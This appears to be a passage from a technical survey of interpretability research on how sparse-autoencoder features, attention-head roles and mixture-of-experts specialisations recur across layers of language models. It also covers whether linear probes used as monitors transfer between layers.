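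Matching features by when they fire, instead of which way they point, gives nearly the opposite picture of depth. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) used 10 million tokens to compare features in the 12-layer model GPT-2 small. They counted a feature as passed through if its activations had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of some feature in the next layer. One feature for panic and fear survived from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 at each step. But more than half of all features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers.

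The two studies differ in the models they used and in how strict their criteria are. A feature in GPT-2's layer 5 responds to the word "special" in several contexts, while a related one in layer 7 focuses on "Special" in the title of a law enforcement official. A language model comparing descriptions might rate these as similar, but their activations would fall well short of a 0.95 correlation. Balcells and his co-authors also looked for vanished features in the part of the next layer's activation that its dictionary fails to reconstruct, but found no sign of them. They suspect that such features split or merge.

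### Carried over or newly written

Matching features between residual-stream dictionaries can't distinguish a feature that a layer copied from one it just computed. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares each feature in the stream after a layer with three dictionaries: one for the stream before the layer, one for the layer's attention output and one for its MLP output. In each dictionary, the method finds the decoder vector with the highest cosine similarity to the feature's own. Matches needn't be one-to-one, so several features can share a predecessor.

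In a hypothetical example, a feature whose best cosine similarity is 0.9 in the preceding residual stream and 0.1 in both sub-modules was probably carried over. If the values are 0.2 in the stream and 0.8 in the MLP, the MLP probably produced the feature. High values in both the stream and the MLP suggest that the MLP modified an existing feature, and low values everywhere leave the feature's origin unexplained. The threshold between high and low has to vary by layer.

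To see how common each origin is, Laptev and his co-authors recorded which of a feature's three closest predecessors were active on the same token. They did this for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, using web text, children's stories, mathematical text and Python code. The results divide the model into three zones:

- In layers 0 to 5, many features had no active predecessor at all.
- In layers 6 to 15, the mix of origins was fairly stable.
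- From layer 16 on, the share carried over from the preceding stream rose, while the share that only the MLP could explain peaked around layer 18 and then fell.

The later a feature appears in this model, the more likely it is to be a copy, so recurrence between layers 20 and 24 is weaker evidence of placement than recurrence between layers 8 and 12.

A causal test gave these labels some support. At layers 6, 12 and 18, the researchers removed a feature's predecessor and checked whether the feature switched off. Removing the closest predecessor was much more effective at switching the feature off than removing one chosen at random from the closest five. Removing a single predecessor had less effect when the feature had active predecessors in both the stream and a sub-module than when it had only one.

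### One dictionary for all layers

Lawson and his co-authors avoided having to match features between layers by training a single dictionary on the residual stream of every layer. They treated the activations from different layers as separate training examples, so a feature has the same direction and index at every layer. Over 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but on any one token a feature was usually active at only one. The researchers had expected features to switch on at one layer and stay active in later layers.

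The variance of the layer number at which a feature is active measures how widely its activity is spread across layers. A feature that is active only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half has a variance of 9 over all tokens, but zero on any single token. In the Pythia models, the average variance of one feature over all tokens was 54% to 88% of the variance for all features together, while the variance on a single token was about 1% to 10% of the feature's own total. If a feature is active at different layers on different tokens, a monitor that reads it at one layer would miss the tokens on which it is active at another.

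Simple copying does not easily explain this. Lawson and his co-authors suggest that the stream drifts, gradually changing direction, so a different dictionary feature may fit the same information a few layers later. Their dictionary also keeps only the 32 strongest features at each layer, so a feature that persists at constant strength could be excluded as others grow. They tried to correct for drift by translating each layer's activations towards the coordinates of the last layer before applying the dictionary. Features then stayed active over somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern was similar.

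A crosscoder, another kind of shared dictionary, reads several layers at once and describes them with one set of features. Its weights can overstate how many layers a feature depends on. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers of four language models. The average feature's decoder vectors had almost equal lengths across layers, scoring over 7 on a scale where 8 means equal weight in every layer. They then blanked out one input layer at a time and measured how much the feature's activation changed. By this measure, the average feature depended on only about two layers. Blanking out layers at random during training, together with a constraint linking the weights of different layers, roughly doubled that number.

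### What decoder cosine misses

SAE Match and the feature-flow method both assume that a feature and its predecessor point in similar directions. But a layer can also compute a new feature from a combination of old ones. Suppose a feature in the residual stream and a feature in the MLP output are perpendicular, and a feature in the next layer points exactly halfway between them. If both earlier features have strength 1, each adds 0.71 to the new feature's score, for a total of 1.41. With a threshold of 1, the new feature activates only when both are present. Its cosine with each of them is only 0.71, and would be lower if the new feature also had a component in a third direction.

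Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, searched for such combinations between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M. Each candidate consisted of a feature in the stream, a feature in the MLP output and the target feature that they jointly predict. They removed the MLP feature on tokens where both predecessors were active, and called the effect strong if the target changed by at least two of its own standard deviations. The effect was strong in 38,125 of 262,735 candidates. In 88.0% of these 38,125, neither predecessor had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the target. With a cut-off of 0.4, the figure was still 62.1%.

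Among candidates where the MLP feature and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% showed a strong effect. Cosine matching is therefore reasonably good at confirming that an MLP wrote a feature directly, but it is a poor way to list everything the feature depends on because it can miss predecessors.

The problem may be less severe in larger models. Droste and his co-authors repeated the test between layers 21 and 22 of Gemma-3-4B. The cut-off of 0.7 missed 53.6% of 12,139 strong effects, and the cut-off of 0.4 missed 18.9%. They checked only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 candidates, so these percentages may not hold for the rest. In both models, they tested only one pair of layers and only MLPs, not attention.

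### Specialisation that comes from the test inputs

Cosine similarity can miss a real connection between layers, and the choice of test inputs can create an apparent difference in placement that doesn't reflect a difference in what the model does. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, call this second error phantom specialisation. They gave five Pythia models a copying task in which the model has to predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They ran the task separately with tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and with a control mixture. For each condition, they extracted three circuits using ACDC, a program that removes connections between attention heads and MLPs as long as the model can still do the task without them.

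The 75 resulting circuits were less specialised than they looked. They contained different connections for different bands, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger, but connections found with one band also helped with the others. In the four models above 70 million parameters, a core common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands did not reliably harm performance. Circuits also differed between repeated runs on the same band. Several sets of connections can do the same job, and small differences in the inputs or the sampling determine which set the program keeps.

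The researchers checked that their tests could detect real specialisation by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests correctly detected that the circuits in those models did different things. The researchers also found that a common way of scoring circuits would have hidden the problem. Keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, instead of only the selected connections, can raise apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

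This work concerns connections between components, so it doesn't show that SAE features have phantom placements. But it suggests that if a feature seems to lie in one sub-module on web text and another on code, one should test each placement on the other kind of text before concluding that the model computes the feature in two places.

### What attention and MLPs write at different depths

The best transformer equivalent of Bozoukov's test would compare labelled features in the attention and MLP outputs at every layer, but the available dictionaries make this difficult. Laptev and his co-authors trained their own attention dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2 2B but had no descriptions of the features. They found that attention rarely wrote a feature, but could not tell which topics those features covered at each depth. At first they suspected that the low count came from how they had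 trained the dictionaries, though dictionaries for a Llama model gave a somewhat similar result.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, dictionaries for the MLP outputs of intermediate layers explain noticeably less of the variation than those for attention outputs or the residual stream. A category that seems to be missing from an intermediate MLP may therefore be in the variation the dictionary failed to capture.

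Sub-modules do differ in more general ways. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found that even within one layer, dictionaries for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output capture different features. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which activations vary, at one "bottleneck" layer in each of two models. Attention raised it by about 5% and the MLP lowered it by about 7%. Both changes appeared on all three datasets in both models, but the measurements cover only one layer per model and don't track any particular feature.

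The attention weights provide evidence of recurrence across nearly all layers. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) looked for coordinates of the residual stream that stand out in these weights at three or more layers. It found 52 in LLaMA-2's key weights, which determine what a token offers for other tokens to attend to, but only one in the value weights, which determine what information the token passes on. One coordinate stood out in the attention output weights at all 32 layers. The difference between keys and values depends on the architecture, as LLaMA-3, whose heads share keys and values in groups, had 44 such coordinates in its value weights. A single coordinate is also not a recognisable property, so its recurrence does not give a monitor anything specific to detect.

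Features in the residual stream seem to have different uses at different depths. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found that features in the middle layers are best placed to influence where the next layer's attention goes, while features in the early and late layers are tied more closely to the input and output words. Two layers can therefore carry the same feature and use it differently.

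### Do head roles recur at the same relative depth?

Researchers can identify some attention heads by their behaviour, without a dictionary. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which lets the model continue a repeated sequence. A function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) located both kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads were generally in the early-middle layers, and function-vector heads were slightly deeper.

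The order of the two roles is more stable than their exact position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reported that induction heads form in the last layer of small attention-only models. In models of five or six layers with MLPs, they form mostly in the second-to-last layer, about 80% of the way through. In models with 24 and 40 layers, most are in the first half. A developer who searched one of these larger models only at the relative depth where induction heads form in the small ones would miss most of them. Architecture may matter too. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found all five induction heads in layer 12 of a model that compresses its keys and values into one shared vector.

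Retraining the same architecture moves heads less. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models from up to 50 random starts and matched each head to the one in another run with the most similar attention pattern. With matches restricted to the same layer, the average similarity in an eight-layer model was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. When they allowed matches from any layer, the best match for most heads was still at the same depth, although many matches in the middle layers came from neighbouring layers. The high scores at both ends of the model should be read with some caution, because heads within those layers also resemble one another and almost any of them would match well.

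Agreement is much weaker between different architectures. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) summarized each head's attention in 67 models, averaged the heads into ten bins by relative depth, and compared the results. The correlation was 0.99 between two sets of documents in the same model, but 0.37 between models of different architectures. *LEMON* (2026) compared an attention signal linked to hallucination in two models, each with 32 layers of 32 heads. The correlation across matching layer and head numbers was 0.04. Arbitrary head numbering explains part of this, but some correlation should have remained if the signal had been concentrated in the same layers of both models.

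Heads recur under the same number when a model's layers started as copies of one another. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) studied a model grown from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating four layers from its middle. After each duplication, the copies trained independently. Strong induction heads ended up at the same head number in layers separated by multiples of four. The twelve strongest descended from four heads in the original model, and ten of them came from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication.

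A looped model, which runs the same block of eight layers twice, showed a similar repetition. An ordinary 36-layer model trained on the same text in the same order did not. A developer can therefore use a head's number and the duplication history to decide where to look for a related head in a grown model.

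## Comparing experts across the layers of a mixture-of-experts model

A dense transformer has one MLP per layer, so the MLP in layer 10 has an obvious counterpart in layer 11. Because the experts in a mixture-of-experts model have no obvious counterparts in other layers, we need a way to match them before we can ask whether similar features recur in corresponding experts.

### How a router chooses experts

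The router gives each expert the score rᵢ·x, where x is the token's residual-stream vector after a normalisation step. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

sᵢ = exp(rᵢ·x) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ·x)

The layer runs only the k experts with the highest weights and adds their weighted outputs to the residual stream. Some models apply the softmax after choosing the experts, so the chosen experts' weights sum to 1.

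Suppose a layer has four experts, uses two per token, and gives a token the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The weights are 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03, so experts 1 and 2 process the token. If a slightly different input raises the third score to 1.1, expert 3 replaces expert 2. A small change in the stream can therefore change which MLPs process the token.

Real layers are much larger. Qwen3-30B uses 8 of 128 experts per token, and DeepSeek-R1 uses 8 of 256. Without a load-balancing penalty, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so developers usually add one to push the router to use all the experts about equally.

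### Matching experts when their numbers mean nothing

Expert numbers are arbitrary within each layer, so experts in different layers have to be matched by behaviour. One option is to match them by the tokens they receive. If each layer sends every token to 8 of its 128 experts and spreads tokens evenly, two unrelated experts in neighbouring layers will share about one in sixteen of their tokens, and a matched pair should share well over that. But neighbouring routers receive nearly the same vector, so they may sort tokens in similar ways even if the experts then process them differently.

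Matching experts by what they write is closer to the idea of a recurring feature. All experts add their output to the residual stream, so we can compare the directions they write in, or the words those directions make more likely. We can't compare their internal neurons this way. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) explains that each expert has its own neurons, so if two prompts go to different experts, there are no common neurons in which to subtract one from the other. The same paper confirmed on two Granite models that the whole layer's output still adds to the stream exactly as a dense MLP's does.

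We can also count how often tokens that use one expert in layer 7 go on to use a particular expert in layer 8. Two experts that are often selected together are connected but not necessarily similar, because one may compute the input that the other uses.

### Narrow tasks or unrelated features

All these kinds of matching assume that an expert has a describable role. Researchers have long disagreed about what that role is, with some reporting experts for broad domains such as biology and others finding that experts respond to particular tokens or grammatical patterns. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts perform narrow tasks. For example, expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE, a small open model, closes brackets in LaTeX, and an expert in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

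To find these roles, Herbst and his co-authors measured each expert's contribution to the stream as its router weight times the length of its output vector. A language model read the 20 text sequences with the largest contributions and wrote a one-sentence label for the expert. A second model then used the label to distinguish 10 passages where the expert was active from 10 where other experts in the layer were active. The researchers did this for every expert in 14 layers across three models. Most labels reached an F1 score above 0.8 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).

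They also tested 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences written to fit their labels. In most cases the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. The 80% figure is weak evidence for the labels, because OLMoE uses 8 of 64 experts per token and would leave out a random expert about 87% of the time. The support for the labels comes from the matching sentences, where the router consistently chose the expert.

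In a separate measurement that did not depend on written labels, Herbst and colleagues grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters. They then measured how far each expert's mix of clusters departed from the layer's average, both for the tokens it received and for the tokens its output promoted. The score for promoted tokens rose sharply in late layers, most of all with 5,000 clusters. This suggests that these experts perform narrow tasks, because an expert for a whole domain would score about as high with 10 clusters as with 5,000. Some of the rise may come from the method, which translates an expert's output directly into words. The researchers note that this translation is unreliable in early layers.

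They also report that single neurons inside experts track concepts better than single neurons in dense MLPs. They trained probes for 58 concepts in 12 models and, for each concept, kept the best layer and, in mixture-of-experts models, the best expert. Qwen3-30B has 48 layers of 128 experts, so they could choose from 6,144 experts, compared with a few dozen MLPs in a dense model. The larger search could account for part of the advantage.

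In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) conclude instead that an expert handles a collection of unrelated features. They trained SAEs and, for each expert, selected the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. They then sorted written descriptions of all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert for a single domain would have all 20 features in one cluster, and random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. Each expert's features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

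These averages don't rule out an expert having a main theme, since an expert with ten features in one cluster and ten scattered over ten others would also occupy 11 clusters. The method also assigned each feature to at most one expert, which could split up a theme that several experts share. Still, the SAE features predicted gpt-oss-20b's routing fairly well, with an F1 of 0.73, so they capture much of what the router responds to.

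Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why training might produce such mixtures. Unrelated features rarely occur together, so they interfere less when they share an expert. Load balancing may also contribute, because the router has to use all the experts even when a batch of training text covers few subjects, so it must split each subject among them.

Both studies reject the idea that experts specialize in broad domains. They disagree about whether one short description can cover an expert, and the disagreement is hard to dismiss because both examined layer 15 of OLMoE. However, Herbst and his co-authors wrote labels from the moments when an expert contributed most, while Lasy and colleagues examined what makes the router choose it at all. An expert could contribute a lot on one task and only a little on many others. Consistent with this idea, the *RouterInterp* descriptions, which combine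 several features, scored only 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b at predicting when an expert was active. Scoring the one-sentence labels on randomly chosen tokens that the expert processed would test the idea directly.

### Neurons inside the experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, partly reconcile these findings by examining individual neurons inside experts. They scored every neuron by its total contribution to the stream, including the router's weight, on text from several domains such as medicine, mathematics and code, and selected the top 6.25% in each layer. In six models, two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of the selected neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6%.

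These neurons are spread unevenly over many experts. Zhou and co-authors called an expert enriched for a domain if it held significantly more than its share of the neurons selected for that domain alone. On average, 13% to 23% of a layer's experts were enriched for a given domain, and they held 66% to 83% of those neurons. The router also tended to send them that domain's tokens, with typical correlations of 0.37 to 0.67 between enrichment and routing preference. Some of this correlation comes from the measure itself, since a neuron in a frequently chosen expert accumulates a higher score. When the researchers corrected for how often the router chose each expert, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.38.

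The router can therefore preferentially send medical text to an expert that also contains neurons that matter for code. This explains how one researcher can find domain preferences in routing while another finds a mixture of features in the same expert. The finding is weaker evidence on whether the expert has one main task, because the study sorted text by domain rather than task.

The format of the text also affected which neurons were selected. Neurons selected on multiple-choice questions overlapped only 35% with those selected on free-form text with similar content, compared with over 60% between samples in the same format. An expert identified as medical may therefore be partly specialized for exam questions.

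### How specialisation changes with depth

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DBES*, a benchmark of expert specialisation, found that patterns with depth differ between models. We might expect these patterns to be similar if roles recurred across layers in a regular way. They recorded routing on nine datasets and scored how far each domain's use of experts departed from even use, where 0 means that the domain uses all experts equally.

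| Model and layer | Mathematics | Medicine | Law | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, first | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, middle | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, last | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1, middle | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

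In Qwen3-235B, most domains use similar experts in the first layer, different ones in the middle layers, and similar ones again at the end. Medicine is an exception, with routing that differs from the other domains from the first layer on. In DeepSeek-R1, the domains start with almost identical routing (similarities above 0.9) and diverge with depth. The table shows this less clearly for software engineering, whose score falls in DeepSeek-R1's last layer. But the score measures how unevenly a single domain uses the experts, so it can fall even while two domains diverge.

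Further training can also change the pattern. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B, the score for medicine is 0.82 in the version trained to follow instructions and 1.90 in the version trained to reason at length. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model reserves its final layers for hard problems. However, their medical data consists entirely of exam questions, and Zhou and his co-authors found that format has an effect, so some of the specialisation may be due to the exam format rather than the medical content.

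Models that process images show another division by depth. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Thinking*, studied Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers. They called an expert mathematical if the router chose it at least 30 percentage points more often on school mathematics problems than on general instructions. To find visual experts, they rendered the general instructions as images and looked for experts whose selection rate differed by at least 20 points between the text and image versions. Visual experts were concentrated in the early and final layers, and mathematical experts in layers 6 to 42.

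This is the closest these studies come to recurrence, because a recognisable kind of expert appears in layer after layer. But Xu and his co-authors identified the experts by the tokens they received. A single early feature for "this is a mathematics problem", carried forward in the residual stream, could make one expert more likely to be selected in each of dozens of layers, and those experts might all do different things. The experts' positions also differ between models. In Kimi-VL, the domain experts appeared in earlier layers, so the researchers had to choose a different range of layers for their experiments.

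### How earlier layers influence later choices

We can trace how a feature written early affects later routing because the router reads the residual stream, the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of earlier layers. *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) splits each expert's score into one sub-score per component, keeping the normalisation factor fixed so that the sub-scores add up to the real score.

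A component affects which experts are chosen only if it changes their scores by different amounts. If layer 4's output raises every expert's score in layer 10 by 2.0, the ranking stays the same. If it raises one expert's score by 1.0 and lowers another's by 1.0, it can change which of them processes the token. The researchers therefore measured a component's influence by the variance of its sub-scores across the experts.

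In OLMoE, the influence of the initial embedding fell quickly with depth. From layer 4 onwards, the outputs of earlier expert layers usually influenced routing more than attention did. Layers 1 and 4 strongly influenced many later layers, mostly because of one expert in each. Li and colleagues also found components with unusually wide influence in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B and Mixtral, though some stood out only slightly from their neighbours.

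A component with high-variance sub-scores may not have changed the outcome, since another component's sub-scores may cancel them. But the result is still a reason to distrust matching experts by the tokens they receive. If routers in layers 8 and 12 both respond to layer 1's output, they will sort tokens similarly even if their experts have nothing else in common.

Some developers try to strengthen the links between layers during training. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, add two terms to the training objective. One penalises experts in the same layer for responding to a token in similar ways. The other, a "coupling" loss, is meant to make tokens follow consistent paths, such as expert 3 in layer 7 followed by expert 5 in layer 8. For each token it is

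R = −Σ_ℓ Σₑ Σ_v sₑ(ℓ) s_v(ℓ+1)

where e runs over the experts in layer ℓ, and v over the k experts in the next layer whose product with e is largest.

This formula rewards consistent paths less directly than its name suggests. For a given token, the k largest products come from the same k experts whatever e we start from, namely those with the highest weights in the next layer. The weights in layer ℓ sum to 1, so the double sum is simply the total weight of the top k experts in layer ℓ+1. In the four-expert example, that is 0.61 + 0.22 = 0.83. The loss therefore rewards each router for concentrating its weight on a few experts, and nothing in it ties a particular expert to a particular partner. (If e runs only over the active experts, the result is the product of two such totals, and the same point holds.)

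Consistent paths can still arise indirectly. Neighbouring routers receive similar vectors, so if both strongly favour particular experts, similar tokens will tend to take the same route. Hu and colleagues report that the two losses together made paths clearer and lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by up to 2.7%. Fine-tuning with both losses also raised average scores on eight benchmarks by 3.9 points for DeepSeekMoE and 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A developer could use the paths in such a model to look for connected experts, but would still have to check whether those experts write similar features.

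### Reading the router or reading the stream

A monitor for a mixture-of-experts model could take its input from the router's choices or from the residual stream. Router choices are attractive because the model computes them anyway and they are compact: eight expert numbers per token and layer, instead of thousands of coordinates. But they contain less information. A weighted sum of router scores is

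Σᵢ aᵢ(rᵢ·x) = (Σᵢ aᵢrᵢ)·x

so a linear probe reading the same vector x can reproduce it by using Σᵢ aᵢrᵢ as its own weight vector. The stream probe can also use all the directions that the router ignores. The final choice of experts discards still more, because it records only which scores were highest. That step is not linear, so a pattern of choices could occasionally make a property easier for a simple classifier to detect, but it can't add information.

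Router choices also vary a lot from one token to the next. In Qwen3-235B, Wang and her co-authors found that at least one expert stayed active for five tokens in a row in only about 3% of cases. This is 32 times their random baseline, so the routing is far from arbitrary, but a monitor would have to combine choices over many tokens. They suggest that the residual stream may smooth out these changes, since the experts can change while the meaning they add to the stream stays much the same.

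In their image experiments, Xu and colleagues took the stream vectors for two digits from text prompts, subtracted one and added the other where the model was processing a picture of a digit. In layers 8 to 42, this changed the answer to an arithmetic problem as intended in over 90% of 100 trials, so the stream represented digits in much the same way for text and pictures. Routing in those layers still differed between the text and image versions of a problem, and the difference was larger when the image was visually complex. A monitor trained on router choices from text could therefore misclassify a picture that a stream probe would classify correctly.

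Frequent use doesn't show that an expert matters either. *From Observation to Intervention* tested whether routing statistics, such as how often a model uses an expert, predict the effect of intervening on that expert. None of the statistics did in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE or DeepSeek-V2-Lite after correction for the number of tests. The experts used most on harmful prompts may therefore not be the ones that produce the harmful answer. Router-based monitors could still work, because a monitor needs only a reliable correlation with the behaviour it is meant to detect.

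Reusing a router-based monitor at another layer is harder still. Its inputs are expert indices, so a developer would have to match the experts in the two layers before using the old weights. A probe on the residual stream at least keeps the same coordinates across layers, whichever experts wrote to them.

There is good evidence that linear probes work on the residual stream of a large mixture-of-experts model. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-3.5-122B to choose between pairs of tasks and used the choices to give each task a preference score. They then trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the residual stream at the end of the task prompt. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.943 with the model's preferences on unseen tasks and 0.872 on topics left out of training. The corresponding figures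 for Gemma-3-27B, a dense model, were 0.867 and 0.834, so sparse routing did not prevent accurate prediction. In both models, the probe also did better than one trained on a separate model's embedding of the task text, which suggests that it used more than information about the topic.

The correlations come from one layer that the researchers selected for the purpose, and they measure how well the probe predicts a score, not how well an alarm threshold works. A direction that a probe can read also may not be useful for controlling the model. Adding the preference direction to the stream strongly changed Gemma's choices but had no comparable effect on Qwen. Gilg and colleagues suggest that sparse routing may be involved. The added vector might, for example, also change which experts later layers use. When they fine-tuned Qwen to play a sadist, probes essentially failed to transfer either way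 between the original and the fine-tuned version, even though both share an architecture and most of their training.

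## Applying a probe to a different layer of the same model

A probe built for one layer of a transformer's residual stream will also run on every other layer, because the stream keeps the same width and coordinates throughout. It may work there too, since the stream carries many features forward. This is useful to developers when the software that serves a model exposes only some layers' activations and leaves out the layer the probe was built for.

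### Scoring every probe on every layer

The most direct test is a transfer matrix. It needs one set of labelled prompts and four steps:

1. Run the prompts through the model once and save the activations of every layer.
2. Set aside some prompts for testing, the same ones for all layers. Otherwise the probe from layer 10 could meet its own training prompts when it reads layer 11.
3. Train one probe on each layer.
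4. Apply each probe to the test activations of every layer, without changing its weights, offset or standardisation, and record the AUROC.

The entry T(i, j) is the AUROC of the probe trained on layer i when it is applied to activations from layer j. The diagonal entries, where i = j, measure each probe on the layer it was trained on, and the other entries measure how well it works on a different layer. A model with 32 layers needs 32 probes and 1,024 scores, but a single pass over the prompts provides all the activations.

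A second matrix holds the cosines between the probes' weight vectors:

C(i, j) = wᵢ·wⱼ / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

If the probes standardise their inputs, their weights apply to rescaled coordinates. Each weight then has to be divided by its coordinate's standard deviation before the comparison, or the cosine will depend on the scaling as well as the direction.

A block in the transfer matrix is a square of high scores around part of the diagonal. A probe trained on any layer in the block ranks inputs well at all the others, so a developer can move a monitor anywhere within the block, provided the threshold still works at the new layer.

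A band, meaning a strip of high scores that fades with distance from the diagonal, appears when the direction turns a little at every layer. Suppose neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.9 and each turn is at right angles to all the earlier ones. The cosine is then 0.59 after five layers and 0.35 after ten. If the two classes form round Gaussian clouds of constant size, a probe that starts with an AUROC of 0.95 would fall to 0.83 after five layers and 0.72 after ten. The first step lowers the AUROC by only 0.02, so a test on the neighbouring layer alone would give little sign of the later decline.

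If the matrix is asymmetric, probes transfer forwards through the network but not backwards, or the reverse. The cosines can't be used to detect this, because C(i, j) equals C(j, i). Suppose layer 5 writes a feature along one direction, and layer 15 adds a stronger version along a perpendicular direction, leaving the first in place. A probe trained at layer 10 uses the first direction, so it still works at layer 20. A probe trained at layer 20 does poorly at layer 10 because it relies mostly on the second direction, which carries no information about the feature at that layer.

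### A break at layer 4 in a Sudoku model

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found a sharp block in a small eight-layer transformer. They trained it on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 97.5% of new puzzles. A Sudoku grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, each of which must contain every digit from 1 to 9. For each of these 27 groups and each digit, the researchers trained a probe to detect whether the group already contained the digit, which made 243 probes per layer. They trained the probes on 5,120 puzzles and tested them on 1,280. Each probe read the stream at the token that marks the end of the clues.

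Probes for which digit occupied a single cell levelled off at about 80% accuracy, while the group probes were perfect in the middle layers. The model seems to organise the grid by the constraints it has to check.

Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the probes to other layers. Probes from layers 1 to 3 failed on every later layer, while those from layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly on one another's layers. The researchers conclude that the representation first appears at layer 4 and stays stable through layer 7.

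The failure of the early probes is less informative than the success of the later ones. New probes became nearly perfect only at layer 4, so the early probes had less to learn from. Exact match is also a very strict measure, because it counts a digit as correct only if the probes are right about all 27 groups. If each probe were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, exact match would be about 6% (0.9²⁷). A shift in the scores could therefore greatly reduce exact match even if the early probes still ranked the later activations fairly well.

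A causal test supports the claim that the model uses these directions. In puzzles where the model was about to place a digit, Kniazev and Fijalkow changed the stream along three probe directions so that the digit appeared to be in the cell's row, column and box already. The model's preferred move changed in 99% of cases. The original move's score (logit) fell by about 25 at layer 4, from an average of 16.8. It also fell by at least 8.7 at every other layer tested, so "absent" may be too strong for the early layers. They caution that they tried only one way of making the change.

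### Two families of layers in Gemma-3-27B

The early layers of a large language model can hold an easily read signal that probes at later layers miss. Gilg and colleagues trained their preference probes at 20 layers of Gemma-3-27B, from layer 2 to layer 59, and correlated the predictions with the model's preference scores for new tasks. The correlation was already about 0.6 at layer 2. It rose smoothly to a plateau between layers 26 and 35, peaking at about 0.83, then declined slowly.

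The cosines divide the layers into two groups, although nothing in this curve suggests a break. Layers 29 to 59 have cosines of at least 0.5 with one another, and at least 0.8 between neighbours. Layers 2 to 17 form a looser group that is nearly perpendicular to the late one. The transfer matrix shows the same division. From about layer 26 onwards, a probe from any layer predicts preferences well at any other, but probes transfer poorly between early and late layers in either direction.

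In Gemma, a new probe trained at an early layer would find a usable signal even if a monitor moved there from layer 32 failed. The monitor's failure therefore wouldn't show that the model had not yet computed the property at that layer. A developer could train the new probe with the old labels, since the prompts and the model are the same.

The early and late probes may also detect different things. Gemma's preferences depend partly on topic, so a probe at layer 2 could predict them fairly well by detecting words that indicate the topic. To check, one could leave whole topics out of training at every layer and see whether the early probes lose more accuracy than the late ones. If they did, the early signal would be a cue correlated with the preference, and no rotation would turn it into the late signal.

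### Perpendicular probes can still agree

The near-zero cosines in Gemma would show little without the transfer matrix, because probes with dissimilar weight vectors can still transfer. At layer 32, Gilg and colleagues also trained separate probes for seven personas that Gemma had adopted, such as a mathematician and a slacker. The probes' weight vectors had an average pairwise cosine of only 0.09 and a maximum of 0.31. Yet the probes predicted other personas' preferences with an average correlation of about 0.44, and for every pair, they did better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences could explain.

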